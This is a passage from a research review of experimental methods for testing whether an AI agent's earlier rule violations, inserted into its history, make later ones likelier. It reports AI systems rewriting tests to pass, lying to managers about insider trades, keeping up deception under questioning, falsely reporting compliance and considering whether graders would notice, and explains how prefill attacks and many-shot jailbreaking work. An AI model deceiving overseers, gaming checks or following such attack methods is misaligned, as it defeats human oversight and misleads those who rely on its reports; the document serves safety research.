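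Detection also depends on how the researchers ask. When Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, its accuracy on inserted reasoning rose from 72% to 96%. The open-weight models (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3) and Gemini 2.5 Flash detected almost nothing in the main test. But Gemma 3 flagged 96% of the texts after the researchers rewrote them in a cutesy internet dialect, so its low score in the main test reflected how little the inserted text differed from its own.

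### Disowned histories in agent tasks

Wang and colleagues also gave models 500 synthetic histories in which an agent steals model weights, sabotages research or accesses data without permission. Each model continued the history by one step and then said whether it had written the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 said it had not written them in 88% of cases.

The 88% figure has no false-positive rate, because measuring one would have required histories in which Opus 4.5 itself had behaved this badly, and these are hard to obtain. A model that disowned 88% of all histories, including its own, would get the same score without recognising anything. On software tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful runs as well as other models' runs. The ethics and power-seeking questions did have a control for this, and Opus 4.5's detection accuracy on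 them was close to chance.

For harmless tasks, the researchers could collect each model's own runs for comparison. Under one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 scored 80% on the software tasks but 50% to 52% on other agent tasks and ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41% on the software tasks and 73% to 74% on the other two. A general ability to recognise one's own work should not vary this much, so the models were probably relying on clues specific to each dataset.

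Success was one such clue, as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attributed successful software runs to themselves more often than failed ones. Gemini wrote "I remember the whole thinking process" about a repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5. This could bias an experiment on violations. If the inserted rewrite makes the invoicing test pass, while the compliant step leaves it failing, the agent may be more inclined to treat the rewrite as its own work. The two arms would then differ in how likely the agent is to treat the step as its own, as well as in whether the step broke a rule.

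Another clue came from the evaluation software, which added hidden tags to the assistant's messages when researchers reloaded saved runs by GPT-5.2. The researchers' viewer did not show the tags, but the tested model received them, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence that the messages were not its own. Removing the tags shifted Opus 4.5's answers by 24 percentage points on chats and by about 9 points in the opposite direction on the software tasks, though the software tasks had only 47 runs. Researchers can rule out this problem by reading the raw text they send to the model.

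### Why the sabotage study found little awareness

UK AISI reports low prefill awareness in all four Claude models in its sabotage continuation evaluation. This seems to conflict with the 88% reported for Opus 4.5 in another study, even though Robert Kirk and Alexandra Souly worked on both.

The most likely reason is that models rarely mention an insertion unless asked. Wang and colleagues asked directly, in a question that named prefill attacks. In another test, they replaced one assistant turn in ordinary conversations and told 14 models only to continue. Each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its continuations, although Opus 4.6 was fairly good at picking out the replaced turns when asked. If UK AISI counted what models said without being asked, a low rate is to be expected.

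The histories and models also differed. Wang and colleagues' histories came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and showed flagrant misconduct. UK AISI repeatedly refined its sabotage histories to make them realistic and ran the models inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Its four models did not include Opus 4.5. Some of the 88% may also reflect a general tendency to answer "not me". Asking the same models the same question about both sets of histories, with honest runs of their own mixed in, would show how much each difference matters.

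The low rate of spontaneous mentions is only mildly reassuring for experiments on carryover. It is some evidence against agents openly dismissing the inserted violation, but they can still respond to it differently without mentioning it, as the preference tests showed.

### Which way the bias runs

Suppose recognition changes the agent's response in a share d of runs, and that in the others the agent responds as it would to a violation of its own. The measured effect is then

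C measured = (1 − d) × C own + d × C recognised

Suppose a real violation raises the later violation rate by 20 percentage points, and the agent recognises 30% of inserted violations as foreign (d = 30%). If it ignores the ones it recognises, the measured effect is 14 points. If it instead takes them as a sign that the operator wants misconduct, and they raise its later violation rate by 40 points, the measured effect is 26 points.

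Some evidence suggests that inserting a violation understates its effect. Macar and colleagues found that inserted sentences had much less effect when they did not come from the model at that point, although those sentences were meant to prevent misconduct. Khullar and colleagues found that models were most lenient towards actions in their own earlier turns when they had really produced those actions, and that this leniency often disappeared when another model had produced them. If leniency makes further violations more likely, an inserted violation would have a smaller effect than a real one.

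The argument that insertion overstates the effect is more speculative. An agent that notices an implausible step may conclude that it is in a role-play or a test where nothing is at stake. Wang and colleagues suspect that their most extreme rewrites drew models into role-play. Higher entropy could also increase violations, because spreading probability over more options makes rare actions more likely, and violations are rare in a well-behaved agent. But Asvin G. and Lindsey used simple prompts and older models, and did not study agents, whose histories are full of tool output.

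### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct way to remove this objection is **on-policy branching**, where the experiment continues from a violation that the agent itself sampled at that step. This also makes the inserted step more likely to affect what follows. When Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into reasoning about blackmail, sentences that the model had produced at that point had no effect on the later text in 11% of cases, compared with 25% to 28% for sentences from other sources.

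The number of samples needed depends on how rare violations are. If the agent breaks the rule once in 10,000 attempts, collecting one violation in each of 20 scenarios takes about 200,000 samples. Collecting examples of serious misconduct may be impossible, since none of the models that UK AISI tested sabotaged research unprompted. If a researcher drops the scenarios that yield no violation, only those where the agent was already prone to break the rule remain, so the result no longer applies to the dropped ones. Changing the rule afterwards takes fewer samples. Menon and colleagues' goal-reversal test did this, turning the models' own earlier trades into violations, but the models were following their instructions when they made those trades.

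**Style matching** takes much less work. Matching the inserted reasoning to five examples of the model's own answers cut Opus 4.5's detection of it from 34% to 6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 89% to 4%. Resistance also fell, but by less. The method therefore removes most signs that someone else wrote the step, but it doesn't make the step one that the agent would have taken. The tested model also has to write the text, and it may refuse to write a violation. Asking another model to imitate the tested model's style may not work as well. In Wang and colleagues' test with replaced turns, several models found imitations slightly more suspicious than ordinary replacements.

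**Same-direction edits** measure the effect of insertion itself. Wang and colleagues inserted text that argued for what the model already preferred, so disagreement could not explain why the model disowned it. For the invoicing agent, the equivalent control inserts a compliant step written in the same way as the violation and compares it with a compliant step the agent took itself. Compliant steps are plentiful, so this adds only one arm to the experiment. The control is imperfect because a violation may look more foreign to the agent than a compliant step by the same writer. In the three models where the difference was clear, the odds of detection in the preference tests were 1.7 to 3.7 times as high for text that opposed the model's view as for text that supported it.

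**Attributing the step openly** to another agent avoids pretending that the model took it, but the experiment then tests how an agent responds to someone else's violation. This suits tasks that several agents share. As an additional arm, it can also help show whether authorship matters. But similar results with and without the attribution would be hard to interpret, because the agent may have recognised the step as foreign in both arms, or its behaviour may not depend on who took the step. A general warning that some text may be inserted is no substitute. It raised Opus 4.5's resistance by 17 to 45 points, but in tests using a whole earlier reply, it also made the model abandon its answer more often when nobody had tampered with anything (12%, up from 1%).

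The remaining remedy is to report detection beside the main outcome, which takes little extra work. Researchers should ask separate copies of the run whether the inserted step was the agent's own, before the agent takes its next step. Wang and colleagues asked afterwards, and in half of the cases where Opus 4.5 detected a whole inserted reply and gave its reasons, it pointed to a contradiction, typically between the inserted answer and its later one. A model may therefore disown a step because it has since done something else. Researchers should also keep the runs in which the agent disowned the violation, since these may be the runs in which it went back to following the rules. They need unedited histories to measure the false-positive rate, and they should word the question in more than one way, because Opus 4.5's score on the question about the software tasks fell from 80% to 52% when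 the wording invited it to reason.

A detection rate can't correct the main result, because it differs from d, the share of runs in which recognition changed what the agent did. A better check is to take a rule that agents break fairly often and compare the effect of inserted violations with the effect of violations the agent sampled itself from the same histories. If the effects are about the same, there is more reason to trust insertion where natural violations are too rare to sample.

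### Which providers still allow it

Providers increasingly block users from writing the start of a model's reply. Anthropic's documentation says that trying to do so returns an error on Claude Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from the agent-software maker Agno, says the restriction goes back at least to the Claude 4.6 models and also applies through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Wang and colleagues tried 75 combinations of model and provider, with models from 14 developers, and only 23 reliably continued a half-finished sentence, including some with models from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Qwen.

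Most prefilled-deviation experiments don't need this feature. An inserted violation is normally a complete earlier turn, and Anthropic still accepts earlier assistant turns as input. Wang and colleagues also gave complete earlier turns to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Researchers can run open-weight models themselves and write anything into the history.

A newer restriction affects edits further back in the history. Claude's reasoning reaches users in encrypted blocks, which they send back with each request. For some accounts and models, Anthropic now returns an error if the messages before one of these blocks have changed. Researchers can drop the affected blocks, but then the model no longer sees that reasoning. In those cases, they cannot remove a violation at step 6 and keep the agent's real reasoning at step 10, and a fair comparison would have to drop the same blocks from the control. Inserting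 a violation at the end of the history avoids the error, but the inserted step has no reasoning block, which may itself be a clue that the model did not write it. A violation sampled from the model has its own block, so researchers can branch from it without changing the history.

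## What prefill attacks and many-shot jailbreaking show

A jailbreak gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Two kinds do this using text that shows an assistant complying. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills the prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions. Both resemble inserting a violation into an agent's history, and both test how earlier text changes what a model does next.

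### How a prefilled opening works

A language model writes its reply one token at a time. It draws each token from a probability distribution that depends on the request, x, and on the reply so far. In a prefill attack, the attacker fixes the first k tokens, ŷ₁ to ŷₖ, and the model continues from there:

yₖ₊₁ ~ P( · | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

The request is the same with and without the attack, so heterogeneity between requests can't explain a difference in what follows.

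The best-known explanation of why this works is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared the chat versions of two small models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with their base versions, which had no safety training. On 330 harmful requests, the Llama chat model opened with one of two stock refusals 96% of the time, and the Gemma chat model opened with a single stock refusal 97% of the time.

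Even a model without safety training usually goes on refusing once its reply has begun with a refusal. The Llama base model gave harmful replies to 69% of the requests, but to only 2% to 16% when the researchers started its reply with a refusal, depending on the refusal's wording. For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85% to between 1% and 14%.

Harmful openings had the opposite effect. The researchers began the chat models' replies with the opening tokens of another model's harmful answers. As they added more of these tokens, the rate of harmful replies rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. They also compared the chat and base models' predictions at each token of a harmful answer. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens but much less after that, so partway through a harmful answer, the chat model's next-token predictions were close to those of a model with no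 safety training.

Qi and colleagues trace this to how developers train models. Human-written example replies rarely start to help with a harmful request and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores only the model's own replies, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful continuation to penalise. When the researchers added training examples that began harmfully and then refused, the models resisted these attacks better.

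*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) adds some support. Its staged training method suppressed unsafe text much further into the reply than standard training did. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale, and the models also resisted prefill attacks better. But the staged training may have changed more than the depth of suppression, so we can't attribute the improvement to depth alone.

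### Measurements from 2026

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) is the largest study of prefill attacks, covering 50 open-weight models. The researchers tried 23 types of inserted opening, with five versions of each, on 179 harmful requests. They gave two automated judges the request and the model's continuation but not the inserted opening, so the attacker's own words could not count as a success. For comparison, they also sent each request 115 times without an opening, the same number of attempts as with one.

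The paper reports detailed results for six large recent models. For five of them, at least one of the 115 attempts succeeded for close to 100% of the requests. The exception was Qwen3-Next Thinking, at 75%. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

These figures are useful for judging security, but they don't measure how strongly an opening affects a reply. An attack that works 2% of the time has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 115 independent attempts. Some models also gave harmful replies without any opening. DeepSeek-R1 did so at least once in 115 attempts for 83% of the requests, so the openings can have added at most 17 percentage points.

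Success depended heavily on the type of opening. A general agreement to help was among the weakest openings, working for only about 20% of requests on average across the six models, even with five attempts each. If appearing to have agreed were enough to make a model comply, this opening should have been one of the strongest.

For closed models, the main sources are the developers' own documents. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, distinguishes partial-turn prefill, where the model finishes an incomplete inserted turn, from full-turn prefill, where the inserted turns are complete and the model writes a new one, as an agent does after an inserted violation. Anthropic describes partial-turn prefill as more powerful.

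Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards, so Anthropic ran most of its alignment tests on Mythos 5. Anthropic found Mythos 5 somewhat more vulnerable to prefill attacks than other recent Claude models. On full-turn prefill, it scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worse than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. It was also more likely to continue misconduct it had supposedly started on its own initiative, which fits its high rate of continued sabotage in UK AISI's tests.

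The full-turn score can be used to rank models, but it doesn't measure carryover. It comes from about 2,900 sessions per model, in which an investigator model can write the system prompt, play the user, insert turns and start again if an approach fails. A judge scores susceptibility only in sessions where the investigator inserted something. No matched sessions have harmless turns in the same places, so the score doesn't separate the effect of the inserted turns from that of everything else the investigator tried.

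Newer models have not become steadily more resistant to prefill attacks. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 is slightly more susceptible to prefill than Sonnet 4.6. It reports no significant regression for Opus 5 on the group of measures that includes full-turn prefill.

### What happens when the reply ends

If prefilled openings work because models tend to finish what they have started, the effect should weaken once the model starts something new. Struppek and colleagues' results suggest that it often does in reasoning models, which think in a separate stage before they answer. They placed the opening at the start of the reasoning. When an attack succeeded, most of these models wrote the harmful content almost entirely in their reasoning and often refused in the answer.

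The researchers reasonably count these cases as successful attacks, since the attacker can read the reasoning. But the refusals are more informative about carryover. The model had just written harmful text beyond the few words the attacker supplied, and it still refused at the next point where a reply could begin.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests a possible reason. The researchers tested how well models' internal states partway through harmful text distinguished it from harmless text. The states at the last word of the text gave a weak signal. When the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn, the states at the marker gave a much clearer signal, which became clearer as the text grew longer. An agent's next step typically begins after such a marker, so the agent may register a violation more clearly at the start of the next step than in the middle of the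 violation.

However, a model can recognise that an action is harmful and still take it. When Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions, Anthropic sometimes found evidence in the model's internal activity that it registered them as transgressive at the time.

Wang and colleagues' tests with harmless preferences allow a rough comparison of unfinished and finished inserted text in one model. Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference about 19% of the time when its answer began with inserted text, and about a third of the time after a complete inserted reply. The model therefore departed from finished replies more often, but it still followed them in most cases.

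Those cases are weak evidence about new violations, because the model was answering the same question again. The follow-up also asked for one final answer, which may have prompted some models to reconsider. Unfinished text did not always influence the model more than finished text did. The model departed from unfinished reasoning about half the time, perhaps because it could still reach a different conclusion before answering.

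### The dose curve in many-shot jailbreaking

Many-shot jailbreaking relies on in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. For example, a model given English words paired with their French translations will translate the next English word into French. In the jailbreak, the examples show an assistant answering questions the model was trained to refuse, and the prompt ends with another such question.

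Anil and colleagues described the attack in 2024. They found that its effect follows a power law across several models and types of jailbreak, a result that *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) replicates on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. If P is the probability that the model assigns to a harmful response after n examples, the simplest form of the law is

−log P = C × n^(−α)

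The left side is the negative log-likelihood, which is large when the model finds the response unlikely. C is its value after one example, and α sets how fast it falls as the number of examples grows. The relationship is a downward-sloping straight line on a log-log plot.

The table works through an invented case in which C is 8 and α is 0.5.

| Examples | Negative log-likelihood | Probability of the harmful response |
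|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

Each fourfold increase in the number of examples halves the negative log-likelihood of a harmful response. This relationship holds throughout, but the probability of the response barely changes at first and then rises steeply. A test with only a few examples could therefore find almost no effect in a model that complies after a hundred.

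Under this law, if a defence doubles C in this example and leaves α unchanged, an attacker needs four times as many examples to reach the same probability. That stops the attack only if the extra examples don't fit in the prompt. A defence that reduces α makes every additional example less useful.

The negative log-likelihood measures how likely the model is to produce one particular response. It doesn't give a violation rate, because a harmful answer can be worded in many ways. A long answer has a tiny probability even if the model is certain to comply, because the probabilities of all its words multiply. The curve shows how the effect changes with the number of examples, but finding the rate of harmful replies requires sampling replies and judging them.

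Another limit, more important for agents, is that the formula has no value at n = 0. Measuring the carryover effect of a single violation requires comparison with a history that contains none, so the formula can't show what the first example does, however well it fits between 1 and 256. A researcher has to measure the behaviour with no examples separately, preferably after harmless exchanges of the same length.

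Few experiments on agents have varied the number of earlier actions, and their results don't look like the curve in the table. In Tian and colleagues' queues, one permitted action was enough to produce violations, and three more added little. In Rodríguez Salgado's scenarios, several models told to stay consistent were near their maximum after one or two harmful actions. These studies measure choices rather than log-likelihoods, so they don't contradict the power law. But they show that the number of examples needed in a jailbreak poorly predicts how many earlier actions it takes to affect an agent.

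### Five differences from an inserted violation

| | Prefill attack | Many-shot jailbreaking | Violation inserted into an agent's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appears to have acted? | The model, in its current reply | An assistant in the prompt's examples | The agent, at an earlier step |
| Is the reply unfinished? | Yes | No | No |
| How many examples are there? | The start of one | Many, often hundreds | Usually one to three |
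| Is a user asking for harm? | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Does the later act repeat the earlier one? | It completes the same act | It repeats the type of act on a new question | It may repeat the act or break a different rule |

The user's request may be the most important difference. In both attacks, the user wants the harmful answer, so a model that goes along with the inserted text is also doing what the user asked. The text only has to overcome the model's training to refuse. When the invoicing agent rewrites a second test, it goes against its instructions, which could make the effect of an inserted violation smaller. The effect could also be larger, because developers train models intensively to refuse requests for weapons and may do much less to stop them rewriting tests.

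Prefill attacks and many-shot jailbreaking both suggest that text already in an agent's context can change what it does next, even when training has made that behaviour rare. Prefill attacks also suggest that, within a single step, an agent that has begun to write a command that rewrites a test, or reasoning that leads to one, will probably finish what it started. This could matter in practice because an agent that samples its words can begin such a command or line of reasoning by chance.

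A prefilled opening shows that a model tends to finish a reply that has begun, but not that a completed violation makes a new one more likely at a later step. A model that wrote harmful text in its reasoning and then refused in its answer continued one violation without going on to commit another.

Qi and colleagues' account doesn't predict carryover between steps either. If safety training acts mainly on the opening of a reply, an attacker succeeds by getting past the opening. When a violation is inserted at step 6, the agent still writes the opening of step 7, so the training can take effect there. But the account concerns refusals of harmful requests. An agent that doesn't tamper with a test doesn't open its step with a stock refusal, so it is unclear how much protection the opening gives.

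The inference from many-shot jailbreaking is strongest when an agent's run resembles the attack. An agent that has already deleted 50 protected files has 50 examples of that act in its history, and in-context learning could well make it more likely to delete the next. The inference is much weaker for an agent with one violation among 30 ordinary steps, because the ordinary steps are also examples, in their case of following instructions. In-context learning also works with harmless patterns such as word pairs, so a long record of violations could influence an agent through repetition alone.

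One experiment could connect the attacks to the question of whether an agent's past violations cause later ones. A researcher could cut the invoicing run at three points: halfway through the command that rewrites the first test, just after the command has run, and several steps later, when the second test fails. Each cut would need a matched control in which the agent works on the software instead. The researcher would measure whether the agent completes the rewrite after the first cut, and whether it rewrites the second test after the other two. A large effect at the first cut and none at the others would mean that starting a violation makes the agent more likely to finish it, but completing one does not make it more likely to commit another. Repeating the third cut with zero, one, four and 16 earlier rewrites would show how the chance of another rewrite changes with the number of earlier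 ones, including the change from none to one.

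## Models that repeat and defend earlier false statements

A model that has said something false often says something else false soon afterwards. This is called doubling down, a term that covers three behaviours with different causes. The first is adding a false claim to support an earlier error. For example, the invoicing agent might wrongly blame a fault on an outside software library, then invent an error message from that library. The second is repeating a denial, such as when the agent rewrites a test, denies it, and denies it again when the operator asks a second time. The third is concealing an act, which the agent can do even if everything it said before was true. For example, it might rewrite the test and report that it left the test files alone.

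An agent that has broken a rule may have a motive to conceal it, which an agent that invents support for an honest mistake lacks. Evidence about false statements is therefore relevant to repeated violations only if researchers can separate the motive to conceal from a tendency to stay consistent.

### False claims that support an earlier answer

The best-known study of supporting claims is by Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, who tested ChatGPT and GPT-4, the leading models of the time. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions, designed so that a wrong answer would need a false claim to back it up:

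- Is a given number prime? The number always was, so a model that answered "No" would have to invent factors.
- Was there ever a US senator from a given state who attended a given college? There never was, so a model that answered "Yes" would have to name someone who didn't fit.
- Given a list of 12 flights, can a traveller get from one city to another? The traveller never could, so "Yes" would require a flight that wasn't on the list.

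These questions take several steps to work out, but the models usually answered before working through them. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 96% of GPT-4's replies and 98% of ChatGPT's. GPT-4 was wrong 83% of the time and ChatGPT 60%, and every wrong answer came with a justification.

The researchers then identified the false claim in each justification and asked the same model about it in a new session. GPT-4, for example, had said that 10,733 was not prime because it equals 3 × 3,577. When asked whether 10,733 is divisible by 3, it said no. The table shows how often models rejected their own false claims.

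| Question set | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claim recognised | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claim recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 82% | 97% | 88% | 94% |
| Prime numbers | 68% | 37% | 75% | 93% |
| Senators | 31% | 64% | 87% | 74% |

The new session is a removal control, since it keeps the claim but removes the wrong answer that came before it. If the false claim that 3 is a factor came from a gap in the model's knowledge, the model should have made the same mistake in both sessions. It judged the claim correctly once the earlier "No" was gone, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that it made the false claim to stay consistent with that answer.

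The control is not fully matched because it also changes the task from writing a claim to checking one, which may be easier. In the prime-number and flight sets, the correct reply to the checking question was always "No", so a model with a habit of saying "No" would seem to recognise its errors. ChatGPT said "No" only 37% of the time on prime numbers, so it had no such habit there, but GPT-4's 93% might reflect one. A cleaner test would ask the same checking question in both the original conversation and a new one, and include some true claims.

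Asking the models to think step by step before answering cut the error rate to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. This delays committing to an answer but also lets the model work through the problem, so the improvement can't be attributed to the delay alone. GPT-4 still made 58 errors, and in 55 of them it identified the claim as false when asked about it separately, so an early mistake in the reasoning can evidently commit a model to a wrong answer too.

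All of this happens within a single reply, as in a prefill attack. In the self-conditioning experiments, errors in earlier turns made later turns less accurate. That is closer to an agent's situation, but the later errors did not support the earlier ones.

### The same error under another name

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared two placements of one error. In one version, the model's own reply began with a wrong answer or a faulty solution, and the model continued from there. In the other, the same text was part of the user's message. Tsui defined the blind spot as the share of corrections lost when the error moves from the user's message to the model's reply:

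Blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in the model's reply) / P(correct | error in the user's message)

Claude Sonnet 4, for example, corrected trivial mistakes such as "1 + 1 = 3" in 99.7% of cases when they came from the user but in only 42.7% when they were in its own reply, a blind spot of 57%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without a reasoning stage. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced that average by 89%, so the models could often correct the error but didn't start to. Models trained to reason had little or no blind spot, which Tsui attributes to training data with many corrections.

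Moving the error between the model's reply and the user's message changes both its apparent author and whether the model is continuing an unfinished reply or starting a new one. Tsui notes that the design can't separate these two effects, so some of the blind spot may come from a tendency to finish a reply already begun.

When Tsui gave small models their own natural errors back as if a user had made them, the models reached the right answer in only 4% to 11% of cases. Zhang and colleagues report much higher averages of 67% for ChatGPT and 87% for GPT-4, but they asked about one isolated claim, whereas Tsui's models had to find the error in a whole solution and then solve the problem. Many of the remaining failures in Tsui's test may have come from gaps in knowledge. So for natural errors, how much consistency contributes depends heavily on the model and the task.

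### Hiding a model's earlier answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of removing a model's earlier answer more directly. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice attributed to another model, and then gave a final answer. The researchers either left the first answer in the conversation or replaced it with "xx".

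| Condition | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of advice | changed 32.5% of the time | changed 13.1% of the time |
| Advice against the first answer | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| First answer attributed to another model, all kinds of advice | 31.3% | 33.2% |

The experiment tested every question both with the model's own earlier answer visible and with it hidden. Seeing the answer made the model much less likely to change it, but this effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. When the model received no advice for or against its answer, it never changed an answer it could see.

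The model had no incentive to defend its answer, since nothing depended on whether it had been right. So a model may defend an earlier statement without any motive to conceal, and repeated denials could come from the same tendency.

An inserted false statement had much less influence, though, when the model could easily see that it was false. In a further test, the researchers asked which of two numbers was even and replaced the model's first answer with the wrong one. The model changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answer. A model that denies editing a file can also easily see that its denial is false if its history plainly shows the edit, so a persistent denial may need a further explanation.

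### Denials under questioning

The standard example of a model defending a lie is a simulated insider trade. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023), GPT-4 played an investment manager at a firm that needed better results. According to *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026), the model received a tip about an unannounced merger, which it could trade on before reporting to its manager. Nobody told it to lie, but it traded on the tip and didn't mention it in the report. The manager later congratulated it on the trade and asked whether it had known about the merger announcement beforehand.

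For *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (December 2024), Apollo Research questioned models that had already acted covertly during a task. OpenAI's o1 usually kept up the deception.

In both studies the earlier misconduct arose on its own rather than by assignment, and the researchers measured later lies only in runs where it had occurred. The insider-trading runs had no comparison arm, but the researchers could have created one by asking models that received the tip and didn't trade whether they knew of the merger. A "no" from those models would have been just as false.

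Shkolnikov's reconstruction of the study includes that arm. He wrote the history himself, always including the tip but varying whether the trade was made, and measured how strongly two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, favoured the concealing answer over the truthful one. The paper doesn't report how the two histories compared, so it doesn't show whether the trade itself made the lie more likely.

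It does report results from varying what the manager knew. The preference for concealment was higher when the manager had no other information about the trade than when she had already seen the tip, by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. The preference therefore depended on whether a lie could still mislead someone. Consistency with the record can't explain the difference, because the answer the models could give away was the same in both cases.

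The size of the effect is uncertain because it depended on the wording of the question. The effect was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the honest answer was "yes", but 8 for Gemma and 1 for Qwen when it was "no". A follow-up on the manager's beliefs was inconclusive. Shkolnikov also varied whether concealment would save the profits from the trade, but the models failed checks of whether they understood the payoffs, so that part can't show whether they were protecting anything.

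Few experiments seem to have randomised an earlier denial and measured the next answer. The closest is part of the dataset in *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of methods for detecting lies from a model's internal activity. A model first played either a liar or an honest speaker for four to eight exchanges, for instance as a battery laboratory answering a buyer's questions about a failed test. The user then asked a pointed yes/no question about the central claim. In 3,101 cases, a model answered from that history with no instruction to lie. Comparing these answers between the lying and honest histories for the same scenario would measure the effect of earlier lies on later ones. The dataset's overall mix of answers does not measure how often models keep lying, because the dataset was built to supply examples for a detector and more than half of its final answers were written under an added instruction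 to lie or tell the truth.

Other recent designs vary fewer factors. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), the system message describes something wrong that the agent has secretly done, but no earlier denial, and a judge records whether the agent admits the act to the user. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes asking models whether their last response, which they had written themselves, contained false statements or left out key facts. Models do not always defend a lie when asked about it. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), models trained to lie often make little effort to hide it, and a question as simple as "did you just lie to me" can be very effective.

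### Concealing violations that agents commit unprompted

Agents do conceal real violations, though how often varies greatly by model. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tests agents that are told to persist with office tasks, and classifies the final reports from runs in which the agent broke a rule. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance in 12 of 20 such runs and Muse Glimmer 30B in 12 of 19. Qwen 3.8 27B did so in none of its 10 runs, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in none of its 5. The six models with the most violations each disclosed them in at most 9 of their 19 or 20 such runs, while the other six each disclosed them in most of theirs.

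Some agents also show awareness in their reasoning that they have something to report. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which agents cheated on programming tasks where a test contradicted the specification. The agent's reasoning identified this conflict in 97% of the episodes, and in 35% the agent considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. What agents told the user again depended heavily on the model.

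Counting each false report as a second violation caused by the first would be misleading. The first violation does cause the report in one sense, because an agent that has followed the rules can't falsely report that it did. But the rate of such reports after a compliant history is therefore zero by definition, so any false reporting would produce a carryover effect, even in an agent that broke no other rule more often than before.

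This is also why evidence about lies is a poor guide to other violations. Once an agent has rewritten a test, it has a new reason to lie, because the lie protects it from the consequences. Rewriting a second test offers no such protection and, if anything, gives a reviewer one more change to find. An agent could therefore keep lying about one violation without ever committing another of the same kind, or it could commit dozens and report them all.

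Some later violations conceal the first one, for example by deleting a log that records it. An experiment that counts all later violations together would not distinguish these from repeats of the first violation.

### Separating concealment from repetition

Adding a control in which the agent had permission for the first rewrite doesn't solve this problem, because that agent also has nothing to hide. Comparing the forbidden and permitted rewrites therefore can't show whether the rule-breaking itself or the motive to conceal it led to later violations.

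A better experiment would vary the motive separately from the history. The history would contain either a forbidden rewrite or a compliant step. In half of the runs with each history, the operator would mention having read the full log of the agent's steps. The agent would then face one of two temptations, a second failing test or a chance to delete the log against its instructions. The rates below are invented.

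| Later violation | Has the operator read the log? | After a rewrite | After a compliant step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the second test | No | 22% | 10% | 12 points |
| Rewrites the second test | Yes | 22% | 10% | 12 points |
| Deletes the log | No | 20% | 4% | 16 points |
| Deletes the log | Yes | 9% | 4% | 5 points |

Deleting the log can hide the rewrite only if the operator hasn't read the log. In this example, the motive to conceal adds 11 points (16 − 5) to the effect on deletions and nothing to the effect on test rewrites. The remaining 12-point effect on the second test can't come from a wish to hide the first rewrite.

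If the operator remarks on the rewrite without objecting, the agent may conclude that nobody minds. That would raise later violations in the runs where concealment is pointless and make the motive to conceal look weaker than it is. A second version avoids this by leaving the operator out. The agent can delete either the log that records the rewrite or an equally protected log from another project. If it deletes only the first, it is probably trying to hide the rewrite. If it deletes both equally often, the earlier violation has made it more willing to break rules in general.

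The matching control for repeated denials is a false statement that doesn't conceal a violation. In one arm, the agent denies rewriting the test in the prefilled history. In the other, it gives the wrong version number for a library. The true answer is equally easy to find in both histories. In each arm, the operator asks the original question again. If the agent repeats the harmless error as often as the denial, a tendency to stay consistent, like the one Kumaran and colleagues measured, would be enough to explain the repeated denials.

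## What carries over from the earlier violation

Suppose the invoicing agent rewrites the second test more often after an inserted rewrite of the first. A wish to conceal the first rewrite can't explain this, because rewriting the second test doesn't hide the first rewrite. Several other causes could, and some would lead to a wider range of violations than others. If the agent only copies its earlier action, the operator can expect more rewritten tests. But if the earlier violation leads the model to act as a careless agent would, the next violation could be quite different, such as deleting customer records.

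### Candidate causes

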